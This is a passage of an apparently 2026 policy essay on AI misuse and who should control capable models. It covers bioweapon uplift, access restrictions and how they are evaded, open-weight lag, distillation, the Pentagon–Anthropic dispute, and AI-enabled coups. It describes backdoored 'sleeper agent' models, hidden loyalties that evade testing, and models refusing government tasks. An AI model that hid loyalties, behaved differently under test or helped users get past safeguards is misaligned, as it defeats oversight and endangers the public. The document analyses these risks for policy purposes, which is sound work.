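Multiplying also makes no sense for steps that are already likely to succeed, because an 80 per cent chance multiplied by 1.4 would be 112 per cent. The two ends of the interval apply only if AI is equally good, or equally bad, at all five steps. A model will probably help a lot with some and hardly at all with others, in which case the extremes would partly cancel out.

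The trial also left out some steps, such as getting hold of materials without attracting attention. AI might help more or less with those than with the steps the trial covered.

Even with better data on uplift, the starting figures would remain in doubt. If the true rate without AI were 0.02 successes a year, ten times the invented rate, the world would still have about a 50 per cent chance of going 35 years without a success. We therefore cannot use a few decades without a success to distinguish a tiny risk from one ten times larger. AI might also change the number of people who try, which the calculation holds at 200.

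### The sceptics' case

#### Materials and practical skill

Sceptics and supporters of wide availability both point out that an attacker still needs materials and equipment that a chatbot cannot supply. For now, this obstacle is weaker than it sounds. American law does not yet require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders, and Amodei, who supports such a rule, cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled a test order that should have alarmed them.

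The argument about practical skill has better evidence. Aum failed despite its money and scientists, and in the laboratory trial almost 95 per cent of the people with AI could not complete the core tasks even with everything provided. Knowing what to do was evidently not enough. Much of the work depends on noticing when something has gone wrong and knowing from experience how to correct it.

Amodei replies that this is just where an interactive model differs from a textbook, because it can help diagnose a failure as it happens. The trial gives his argument limited support. People with AI got further through most stages, and many made little use of the models' ability to interpret photographs. Later models may also make fewer of the errors that misled the participants. Only another trial could establish whether that would be enough for participants to complete the work.

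#### Holding a group together

A large conspiracy is hard to keep secret, and its leaders have to stop members from leaving or talking. In 1989 members of Aum killed a follower who wanted to leave. The cult later dismantled its facilities because it feared the police. If AI replaces some of the specialists a plot needs, fewer people have to know about it. Suppose each member has a 5 per cent chance of giving the plot away in a year, independently of the others. A group of twelve would then have about a 54 per cent chance of staying secret for the year, and a group of two would have about a 90 per cent chance.

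A pair would also have less money, fewer people to do the work, and nobody to correct a mistaken leader. The company whose model they used might also notice them, unless they had the hardware to run a capable open-weight model.

#### Whether people would use the skill

Amodei thinks the strongest objection is that few violent people might want to carry out a biological attack, even if AI made one possible. They could infect themselves, they could not easily choose their victims, and a disease does not satisfy the combat fantasies that attract many killers. Most would also lack the patience for months of careful work. Amodei would bet against an attack happening immediately after the means become widely available.

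But he thinks this protection is too weak to rely on. Ideological terrorists can be patient, as the hijackers of 11 September 2001 were, and even if the motive is rare, one successful attack is enough. In *On the Adolescence of Technology*, Thezvi largely accepts the sceptics' account of the past, that people who seriously attempt such attacks are rare and mostly incompetent. But he points out that the damage varies enormously between attacks, so the first to succeed could be catastrophic. Years without an attack would also lead people to relax before it happened.

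## Can restricted access keep dangerous capabilities from hostile users?

If a single successful attack could be catastrophic, there is a strong case for keeping the most capable models away from the few people who would attempt one. Developers try several barriers to do this, most of which work only while a model stays on their own servers.

### The barriers and whom they stop

The easiest barrier to set up is training a model to refuse harmful requests. Refusals deter people who ask openly and give up easily, including some who are acting on impulse. They are much less effective against a patient user who hides the purpose of a request.

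Developers therefore add filters, separate programs that check a request before the model answers it, or the answer before the user sees it. A filter can block a dangerous answer that the model would otherwise give. But attackers and defenders often need the same information about a software flaw, so a filter strict enough to obstruct attackers also obstructs defenders, and loosening it helps both. Anthropic addresses this by offering one model in two forms, according to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, an unofficial guide. Claude Fable 5.1, available to anyone since 1 September 2026, declines high-risk requests about cybersecurity and the life sciences or passes them to a different Claude model. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, and only vetted organisations can use it.

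Account monitoring looks for patterns across many conversations, so it can catch someone who splits a harmful project into innocent-looking pieces. But it often catches them only after they have received some help, and a banned user can return under another name, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did. OpenAI's monitoring of GPT-6 Astra can stop potentially unauthorised activity as it happens. The company also believes, based on later tests, that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the July break-in at Hugging Face. If so, those safeguards protect outsiders only when the company turns them on, which it may not do in its own experiments.

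Identity checks link an account to a real person or organisation, which makes a ban harder to evade. They also let a company attach conditions to access. OpenAI, for example, forbids users of its Trusted Access programme for security work to share or sell their access, or to test systems without the owner's authorisation. These checks deter ordinary criminals, who don't want to be identified. They are less effective against a spy with a convincing front company, or someone using a customer's stolen access keys, as the French-speaking activist did.

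All these barriers fail if someone steals the model's weights, because the thief can run the model on other computers. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It is also replacing software from outside suppliers, which a hacker might tamper with, and plans to move more research into secure environments so that rivals cannot steal its training methods. Amodei said the 18,000 security problems Anthropic had fixed were typical of what AI was uncovering across the industry. Other developers therefore probably have thousands of similar problems, and some may not have looked for them. Better security should keep out most criminals, but nobody outside the companies can tell whether it would stop a leading intelligence service that made the theft a priority.

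Testers have found failures in developers' safeguards, which is why companies combine several of them and sometimes withhold a model altogether.

### Three restricted releases

In a restricted release, a developer gives only selected users access to a model or to its most dangerous abilities. Three American developers did this in 2026 with models that were unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. All three wanted defenders to repair important systems before attackers had similar tools.

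Anthropic acted first, announcing Project Glasswing on 7 April, a programme that gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. The software developer Simon Willison accepted the company's reasoning in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), noting that the model had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, hosts the model for some users. According to its *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026), access went first to companies critical to the internet and to maintainers of open-source software on which hundreds of millions of people rely.

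OpenAI restricted only Astra's advanced cyber functions. It first gave them to testers responsible for protecting critical infrastructure, including the US government, an OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026). OpenAI did not name the other testers. It planned to widen access through Daybreak Blue, one of two levels in its programme for approved defenders. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* describes the other level, Daybreak Red, which offers models specially trained to find unknown flaws and show how an attacker could exploit them.

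Google launched Gemini 4 Argon without its usual guardrails for selected members of its Fairwind Program on 30 September, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026). The program gives priority to defenders such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies (Google DeepMind, *Fairwind Program*). Participants may let only their internal security teams use the models, and must protect the accounts with more than a password (Google, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*).

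| | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company restricted | The whole model | The advanced cyber functions | The whole model, at launch |
| First users | About 50 organisations, rising to about 200 in June | A small group of testers, mostly unnamed | Selected members of a programme with more than 650 participants |
| Main criterion | Software or services that very many people depend on | Responsibility for critical infrastructure | Importance of the systems they defend |
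| Who had to wait | All other customers | Everyone else, for advanced cyber work | Everyone else, with paying developers and top-tier subscribers next |
| Published result | More than 10,000 serious flaws found by early June | None at launch | A critical flaw in hospital software |

#### What defenders did with the time

Anthropic has published the most about results. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company's partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about eight weeks, an average of roughly 200 for each of the first 50 organisations. Anthropic then invited about 150 more organisations. Google's main example comes from Wiz, a security company that Google agreed to buy in 2025. ENTER.CO's *Gemini 4 Argon* reports that Wiz used Argon in a demonstration to find a flaw in software used by hospitals in several countries, and that the flaw could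 have exposed sensitive personal information.

These figures count flaws discovered, and a flaw remains dangerous until someone writes a fix and every user installs it, which hospitals in particular are slow to do. Fixes can even help attackers for a time, because in open-source projects anyone may be able to read a fix before users receive the update. The research organisation Epoch AI tested this danger with GLM-5.3, the Chinese open-weight model. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which summarises the result published on 29 October, the model turned security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped into working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, for roughly $1,000 each. A defender who finds thousands of flaws therefore also has to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

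#### Leaks and favouritism

Each organisation a company admits gives intruders more ways to get in. If each of Anthropic's 200 partners let 20 employees use Mythos Preview, a spy could try to hack or buy any of 4,000 accounts, or impersonate their holders. An intruder would also get a less restricted model than the public has. *Project Glasswing*, a set of notes on Anthropic's technical report, says the company monitors these trusted users for misuse but does not block their exchanges with the model.

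Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that a few unauthorised people had gained access to Mythos Preview through a contractor's environment, and Anthropic said it was investigating. Such access is much less serious than theft of the model's weights, because the model stays on the company's servers and the company can close the account.

There is less evidence of unfair selection. Dora, a blogger for the AI vendor WaveSpeed, lists launch partners including AWS, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google and JPMorgan, all large American companies. Amazon, Google and Broadcom also supply Anthropic with computing or equipment. But a large part of the internet depends on systems they run, so an impartial official might well have chosen them too. By June the programme had partners in more than 15 countries, reportedly including Samsung and NATO, according to 9to5Mac (2026).

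Small organisations have a stronger complaint. A regional hospital or a town's water company may be easy to attack, but it serves too few people to reach the top of such a list. It benefits when a large supplier repairs shared software, but that doesn't fix weaknesses in systems that only it uses. Outsiders cannot examine OpenAI's choices without the names. Fortune adds that OpenAI regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, which gives the company a commercial reason to approve more customers.

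### How soon others can download the same ability

Restricted access can keep dangerous capabilities from hostile users only until someone publishes an open-weight model that can do the same things. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models released since January had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months. The estimate uses an index that combines many tests into a single score. The average gap on that index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

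Researchers measure a lag by taking an open model's score and finding when a closed model first reached it. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when it came out with open weights in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November 2025, so Kimi was still slightly behind a closed model five months older. But Epoch's margins of error are wide, from 148 to 159 for Kimi and from 151 to 161 for Gemini, so the lag for any one pair of models is much less certain than the average lag.

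*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), compares models' hacking ability on 70 short tasks. The tasks range in difficulty from those suited to a technically minded beginner to those for an expert with ten years' experience, and each model had five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of February, a lag of four months. On the practice network with 32 steps, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. In 2025, AISI found lags of six to ten months.

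AISI considers the practice networks weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. It probably underestimated the open models slightly, since it did not try to maximize their performance. Safeguards hardly interfered with the tests. The price would not deter many attackers either. A long run on a practice network cost about $85 with the closed Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which was less capable.

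Later tests found a somewhat longer lag. On 16 October Epoch AI put GLM-5.3, by then the strongest open-weight model on its cyber index, six to seven months behind closed models. The British institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, also jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 real flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs website code, recording how far each model got towards a working attack. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but far worse than the leading American models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with these tasks.

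So defenders in the restricted programmes can expect roughly half a year before anyone can download a model with comparable hacking ability. Helen Toner calls this period the adaptation buffer. The estimate is rough because Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance, and AISI warns that its results do not predict how soon open models will repeat it.

### Why the average can mislead

A single score combines many abilities, but an attack may need only one. Suppose a closed model passes 60 per cent of tests in biology and 60 per cent in hacking, while an open model passes 30 per cent in biology and 90 per cent in hacking. Their averages are equal, but the open model is far better at hacking, which is the ability a ransomware gang wants. Closed models can also be ahead in hacking. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, it judged the model probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber work when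 it was released, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

An attacker also does not need the most capable model. The model used in Epoch's Firefox attacks was six or seven months behind the frontier, but its attacks still worked against unpatched browsers. Restricting access to more advanced closed models does not delay a danger that existing open models already pose.

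The figures provide almost no guidance on biological weapons. AISI tested only cyber abilities and cautions against drawing conclusions about others. The lag in biology could be longer, because a developer can remove dangerous material from training data, or shorter, if the relevant knowledge comes with general scientific ability. Even a precise estimate would show only when a model could give the right advice, and in the laboratory trial with volunteers, advice alone rarely let novices finish the work.

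### Copying through a model's answers

A rival can learn from a closed model without stealing its weights. In distillation, a developer asks one model a very large number of questions and trains another to imitate the answers. Companies often do this legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models. But in February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

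Copying in this way shortens the lag because the imitator can skip much of the research behind the original answers, but it does not reproduce every ability. The Decoder's article on Kimi K3 suggests that distillation may explain why the model was so far behind on attacks, possibly because public versions of American models refuse to write them and so provide few examples to copy. If so, the safeguards that keep dangerous skills from users also keep them out of imitations.

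Restricted release gives even stronger protection against distillation, because copiers need access to a model to collect its answers. The developer of a public model has to detect data collection spread across thousands of accounts, each of which may look like an ordinary customer's. Identity checks make fake accounts more expensive, but they also burden millions of honest users.

### Chinese developers become more cautious

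Until the summer of 2026, Chinese developers were the most likely to make a restricted capability free to download. Several have since changed how they release their strongest models. In an early example, Z.AI delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3. In the autumn, Alibaba introduced its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Tencent reduced the hacking ability of its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Ding and Anderson link these decisions to pressure from Beijing in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

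On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the list whose export they ban or license. Companies had to start registering relevant exports at once, before the rules were final, which ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes as unprecedented for this list. The draft would ban the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks. According to Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026), it would also restrict large models that meet certain criteria, such as exceeding 10²⁶ training operations, exceeding two trillion parameters or ranking in the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. Foreigners could still use many Chinese models over the internet, where developers can monitor their use.

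DeepSeek published its own release rules in December, and TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) summarises them. The company compares each new model with existing ones in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. If the model is weaker than the best open-weight model in an area, DeepSeek may publish it. If it is as good or better, the company must analyse the danger further, reduce it and get approval. If the model reaches the world frontier, DeepSeek must document a sufficient safety margin before releasing the weights. It tests open-weight candidates without the safeguards of its online service, since downloaders will not have them.

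This is a substantial change for a company known for open releases, although DeepSeek, like American developers, judges its own margin. Hackers had already used one of its models to attack organisations in 14 countries, according to research by the security company CrowdStrike that Ding and Anderson cite. Older weights remain in circulation, and Chinese developers still publish new ones. On the day of DeepSeek's announcement, TechNode reported that Alibaba had openly released a smaller Qwen model. Removing hacking material from training data makes misuse harder, but Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that no method could eliminate the risk.

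China's export controls would not protect Chinese dissidents or the state's foreign targets, because Chinese agencies would still have access. Ding and Anderson quote one analyst who thinks Beijing increasingly sees these capabilities as strategic assets, which would give it reason to build them as well as to keep them from foreigners.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even if most developers are careful, one release can make a dangerous capability available to everyone. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the general problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). They imagine scientists who have accidentally created an airborne form of HIV and must decide whether to publish. Most think publication is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, after which the others can no longer keep it secret.

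The difficulty arises even when everyone means well. Suppose five developers estimate the net benefit to society of publishing a model's weights, in billions of dollars, as −25, −18, −12, −3 and +4. The average is about −11, so if they decided jointly, they would keep the model closed. If each can act alone, the developer who estimated +4 publishes the weights. The more people can act, the more likely it is that at least one of them is too optimistic.

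If each of five developers has an independent 5 per cent chance of mistakenly releasing a dangerous model, the chance of at least one such release is:

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 22.6 per cent

With ten developers, the chance that at least one makes a mistake rises to 40.1 per cent. Halving each developer's chance of a mistake would lower this to about 22.4 per cent, so if the number of capable developers doubles, each has to be about twice as careful to keep the overall risk roughly the same.

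Real developers' mistakes are not independent, because they read the same research and use similar tests. If all five always made the same judgement, the chance of a mistaken release would still be 5 per cent. But one developer's release can increase the danger by leading others to follow, because several safety frameworks compare a new model with what is already available. Under DeepSeek's lowest tier, for example, once a less careful company publishes a stronger open-weight model, DeepSeek can release anything weaker without the additional steps.

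Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position give weight to the views of others who could have acted but chose not to. A developer might, for instance, delay publication until most of its peers agreed publishing was safe. The reverse problem occurs when any one party can block an action. If ten regulators each had a veto, one of them would sometimes overestimate the danger and keep a useful, harmless model off the market.

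### Which hostile users restrictions hold back

Restrictions work best against people who rely on a mainstream chatbot and lack the patience or skill to find a substitute. A refusal may permanently stop someone acting on impulse, and monitoring may bring them to police attention. Slightly more determined people can look for an open-weight model, but the best ones are too large for a home computer. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card took up to a year to match frontier models. A lone attacker who wants to avoid a company's monitoring may therefore wait longer for a given capability than a group that can rent or buy powerful machines.

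Criminal gangs and armed groups with some money and technical staff cannot easily get into a vetted programme, but within months they can probably run an open model with much of the ability the programme restricted. Defenders can run the same model, and Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system able to stop one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't adapt that fast. Delangue's argument is strongest for organisations with security staff to run such a system, and many hospitals have few such staff.

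Restricted access hinders leading intelligence services less than other hostile users. They already have skilled hackers and can try to steal model weights, and China's services can also turn to domestic developers, which could hardly refuse. Restrictions may still deny them the newest model for some months and force them to spend effort on theft. The GTG-1002 hackers used Claude even though Anthropic does not offer it in China, which suggests that American models were worth some trouble to them.

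Restrictions also barely affect governments that want to watch or manipulate their own citizens, because open models have been able to do the routine translation and programming this requires for years.

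## Would governments hold this power more safely?

Access restrictions constrain governments least, which can buy, build or steal capable models and have police and soldiers to act on the results. Yet several proposals for controlling AI companies would give governments more power over those companies. How safe that would be depends partly on the kind of power. An official who can block a dangerous model, like an aviation regulator who can ground an airliner, does not gain the use of it. A defence ministry would gain much more power if it could make a developer remove a model's limits.

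### What governments have that companies lack

Voters can dismiss a government but not a company's directors. Courts can make officials and companies hand over documents, and judges usually publish their reasons. Intelligence agencies can learn from informants and intercepted messages that a group is planning an attack, while a developer sees little beyond what people type into its own products. A government can also impose rules on every developer in its territory.

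These strengths are weaker when officials act in secret. Voters cannot punish officials for a misuse of AI that the government has classified, and people under surveillance rarely learn enough to sue. Governments also command armies, police forces and prosecutors, so they could do more harm with a capable model than most companies could.

Elected leaders sometimes dismantle the checks on themselves. Hugo Chávez won a free election in Venezuela in 1998, and he and his successor then took control of the courts and the electoral authority. In its *Democracy Report 2025*, V-Dem, a Swedish institute that rates political systems, counted 45 countries becoming more autocratic. Any power over AI that citizens give to a government they trust will pass to the next government.

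### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The United States tested some of these checks in 2026. Its defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to accept a contract allowing the use of Claude "for all lawful uses", according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

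Anthropic's terms already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The company agreed to drop most of its limits but insisted on keeping two, against lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. For example, an agency can buy people's location records from data brokers, and a model could combine them with other purchased records into files on millions of people.

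The department replied that a supplier should have no veto over military decisions. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, also said Anthropic had told him officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defends the department on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He argues that a military cannot plan properly if an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product.

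This argument has force, since nobody elected Dario Amodei. But "lawful" includes anything Congress has not yet thought to forbid, and government lawyers often decide in secret what the law allows. The argument therefore supports having Congress set the limits more than it supports leaving the department without any.

#### The government's measures

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to accept. He threatened to label it a supply chain risk if it refused, a label the government normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because together they implied that the company was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

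Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with it. Read literally, Hegseth's order covered Amazon and Google, which provide much of Anthropic's computing and also sell to the military. The department then issued formal designations under two laws.

Officials did not consistently treat Claude as dangerous. On 4 March, a day after the date on the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract. The military had reportedly used Claude in the January operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) summarises a CNBC report that the military kept using Anthropic's models during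 the war with Iran, after the talks had collapsed.

#### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic had to challenge the designations in separate courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures within about a month and ruled on 27 August that they were illegal. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism of the government and had not given the company a fair hearing first. The law behind this designation concerns adversaries who might sabotage a system. But Anthropic cannot see, change or shut down a model once the department has installed it, so the disputed limits were only contract terms. Lin left the department free to choose another supplier.

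The federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) upheld the second designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The law behind that designation also covers a supplier who might "otherwise manipulate" a product, and the majority held that this did not require malice. It was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply an altered version, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority feared that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down during an operation (Military Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). It also concluded that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's opinions (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026).

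Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law did not treat "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

Commanders need to know that a system will work in combat, and the majority noted that Claude had refused tasks from government users more than once. But the department tests each new model before using it, and Anthropic's lawyer argued at the May hearing that officials could decline to buy one they disliked (Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026)). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer also worries about how far the majority's reasoning could extend, asking whether a cloud provider would become a supply chain risk by saying it would cut off service over unpaid bills.

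On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. On 18 November, the government urged the judges to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided by early December. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work (Associated Press, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*), but Lin's ruling blocks the much wider bans of February.

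#### How the rest of the industry responded

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon hours after the government broke with Anthropic. Sam Altman said the agreement respected the same two principles, a ban on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force. Amodei, whose company had just lost the business, told his staff that the technical protections in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater". Google also signed a deal with the Pentagon later in the year.

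Some OpenAI and Google employees took the other side, filing a brief in their personal capacities in support of Anthropic. Former military leaders and 149 former judges filed separate briefs, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The Pentagon found another supplier the same day, so one company's refusal protects the public only a little unless its rivals refuse too. The courts quickly restrained the government, but Anthropic could afford to fight two cases while losing, by its own estimate, billions of dollars in business. A smaller developer might have accepted the Pentagon's terms before a judge reviewed them.

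### How AI could help a small group seize power

Governments have long abused their power over companies. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes a newer danger. The paper, published by the research organisation Forethought, argues that a very small group, or even one person, could use AI to take over an established democracy if AI systems outperformed people at most of the relevant work, such as strategy, weapons development and hacking.

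#### Replacing people who might refuse

A ruler who breaks the law needs other people to carry out the orders. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to parliament. Many of them avoided using force, and enough lawmakers got inside to vote the decree down within hours. Armed drones and automated police systems would follow such orders unless someone had designed them not to.

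As an invented example, suppose a coup needs the obedience of 20 commanders and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of obeying. The chance that all of them do so is:

0.9²⁰ ≈ 12 per cent

If AI systems loyal to the ruler replace 15 of the commanders, only five people can still refuse, and the chance rises to:

0.9⁵ ≈ 59 per cent

Real commanders watch one another, so their decisions are not independent. But the fewer people a ruler needs, the fewer there are who might refuse an order or warn the public.

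#### Hidden loyalties

Someone who controls a model's training could make the model secretly loyal to one person. It would behave normally in tests, then act for that person once an army or ministry depended on it. If the model helped build its successors, it might pass the loyalty on.

Evan Hubinger and colleagues tested part of this idea in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained models to write secure computer code when a prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Ordinary safety training often failed to remove the behaviour. This suggests that a developer could not rely on such training to remove a model's hidden loyalty to a person. However, the trigger in the experiment is much simpler than a loyalty of that kind, and nobody has publicly identified a deployed model that has one.

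#### Exclusive access

A few officials or executives could also keep the best system for themselves and use it to plan, hack or persuade while everyone else had weaker ones. Anthropic briefed senior officials about Mythos before anyone outside the company could use it. A less open developer could have used such a model for months before any official knew what it could do.

Company heads could take all of these routes. They are best placed to build a hidden loyalty into a model because they direct its training. An army that ran on their models might also obey them. A president already has an army but would need a suitable model. Wiblin therefore thinks it is most dangerous to give control of AI companies to the people who already control the armed forces and intelligence services. This is partly why he wants American states to keep regulating AI for some time.

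#### Safeguards and objections

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers and governments to agree on rules against using AI for a coup, and independent auditors to check AI systems for hidden loyalties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several suppliers, and developers to share their most capable systems with more than one institution, so that a legislature or court could have AI as capable as the executive's.

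Some evidence suggests that audits can work. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and had four teams audit it. Three teams found the aim, but the fourth, which did not have the model's weights or training data, failed. Auditors would therefore need much deeper access than ordinary customers have. Even then, a determined plotter might hide an aim better than the researchers did.

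Sceptics can object that today's AI cannot do most of the work of soldiers and officials, and that armies are slow to replace people. That makes a coup of this kind unlikely soon, and slow adoption gives legislators time to set rules before the systems are in use. But a plotter would not have to automate a whole army, since a small loyal force can sometimes hold a capital.

AI that refuses unlawful orders would remove much of the danger, but someone has to decide in advance what counts as unlawful, and a mistaken refusal in battle could lead to deaths. The D.C. Circuit accepted a closely related fear as grounds for excluding Anthropic. Under its ruling, a supplier that built refusals into a military model against the Pentagon's wishes might lose its contracts, so Congress would probably have to require such refusals. Sharing powerful systems with more institutions would also give thieves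 more targets.

### How autocratic governments get AI lawfully

An autocratic government can gain power over AI without a coup by owning a developer, directing one by law, buying its products or investing in it.

China combines its legal powers over DeepSeek and Alibaba with government spending. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, studied the effect of such spending by comparing local unrest in China with purchases of facial-recognition systems. Local authorities bought more of these systems after unrest, and the purchases then made further unrest less likely. Companies that won the contracts also developed more new software afterwards, including commercial products. Both the government and its suppliers therefore had a reason to continue, though facial recognition is a much narrower technology than a language model. Chinese military bodies have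 since sought systems that use DeepSeek's models, according to tenders that Reuters examined in 2025.

The United Arab Emirates relies more on ownership and investment. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the president's brother and national security adviser, chairs both the AI company G42 and MGX, an investment company with stakes in several American developers. In May 2025 G42, OpenAI and several partners announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt data centre that is part of a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. The host government would control the land, the electricity supply and the local police. In a crisis, that control could give it more leverage than a minority shareholding, though the United States can set conditions on the chips through export licences.

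#### Amodei's message on Gulf money

Anthropic turned down Saudi investment in 2024 on national security grounds. In his leaked message of July 2025, which WIRED published, Amodei told staff the company would now seek money from the Emirates and Qatar. He estimated that the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and thought Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without that money. He admitted that the investment would probably enrich dictators and said he was not happy about it, but he thought it was very hard to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever profit from its success.

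Amodei was willing to accept investment from Gulf funds but opposed putting large training clusters in the Gulf, because an autocratic government could use them to gain military power or put pressure on democracies. He wanted the investments to be purely financial and give the funds no control, and Anthropic's voting rules do prevent the funds from having power over its board.

Amodei conceded in the message that such backers could still gain some soft power. His argument resembles the one for racing, since any developer can claim that refusing the money would only help a less careful rival. His argument is weaker now that Anthropic has raised so much from its listing. But Anthropic can no longer easily choose its investors, because any state fund can buy its listed shares.

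### Which public authority

Supporters of government control have to say which part of government would hold the power. The table compares three arrangements.

| | One executive agency | Agencies, courts and states together | An international body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Can hire specialists and read classified intelligence, if it has the budget | Several bodies need specialists or must share one testing centre | Can draw on many countries, but members may withhold secrets |
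| Independence | Strong from companies if well funded; weak from the president | Different voters and officials choose the people in charge | Not under one leader, but reliant on members for money and access |
| Speed | Hours or days | Days for an emergency order, months for a full case | Slow, unless members agree its powers in advance |
| Resistance to abuse | Weak; one official can threaten a company | Strongest, because others can act or object | Hard for one country to capture, but a powerful member can ignore it |

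An executive agency can act quickly. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to interrupt access to two of Anthropic's models without first going to court. But officials can also use this power to obtain favours. Wiblin expects that some people in the Trump administration would use broad discretion over AI to extract political concessions from Anthropic while ignoring dangerous research. The power to block a model is safer than the power to command one, but it still lets officials threaten a company's income.

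Dividing the authority makes it less likely that one negligent or corrupt official will let a dangerous model through. Suppose three bodies can each block a model, and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of missing a serious danger. The chance that all three miss it is 0.8 per cent. This benefit shrinks if they all rely on the same tests. But if each also has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly blocking a safe model, the chance that at least one does so is about 14 per cent.

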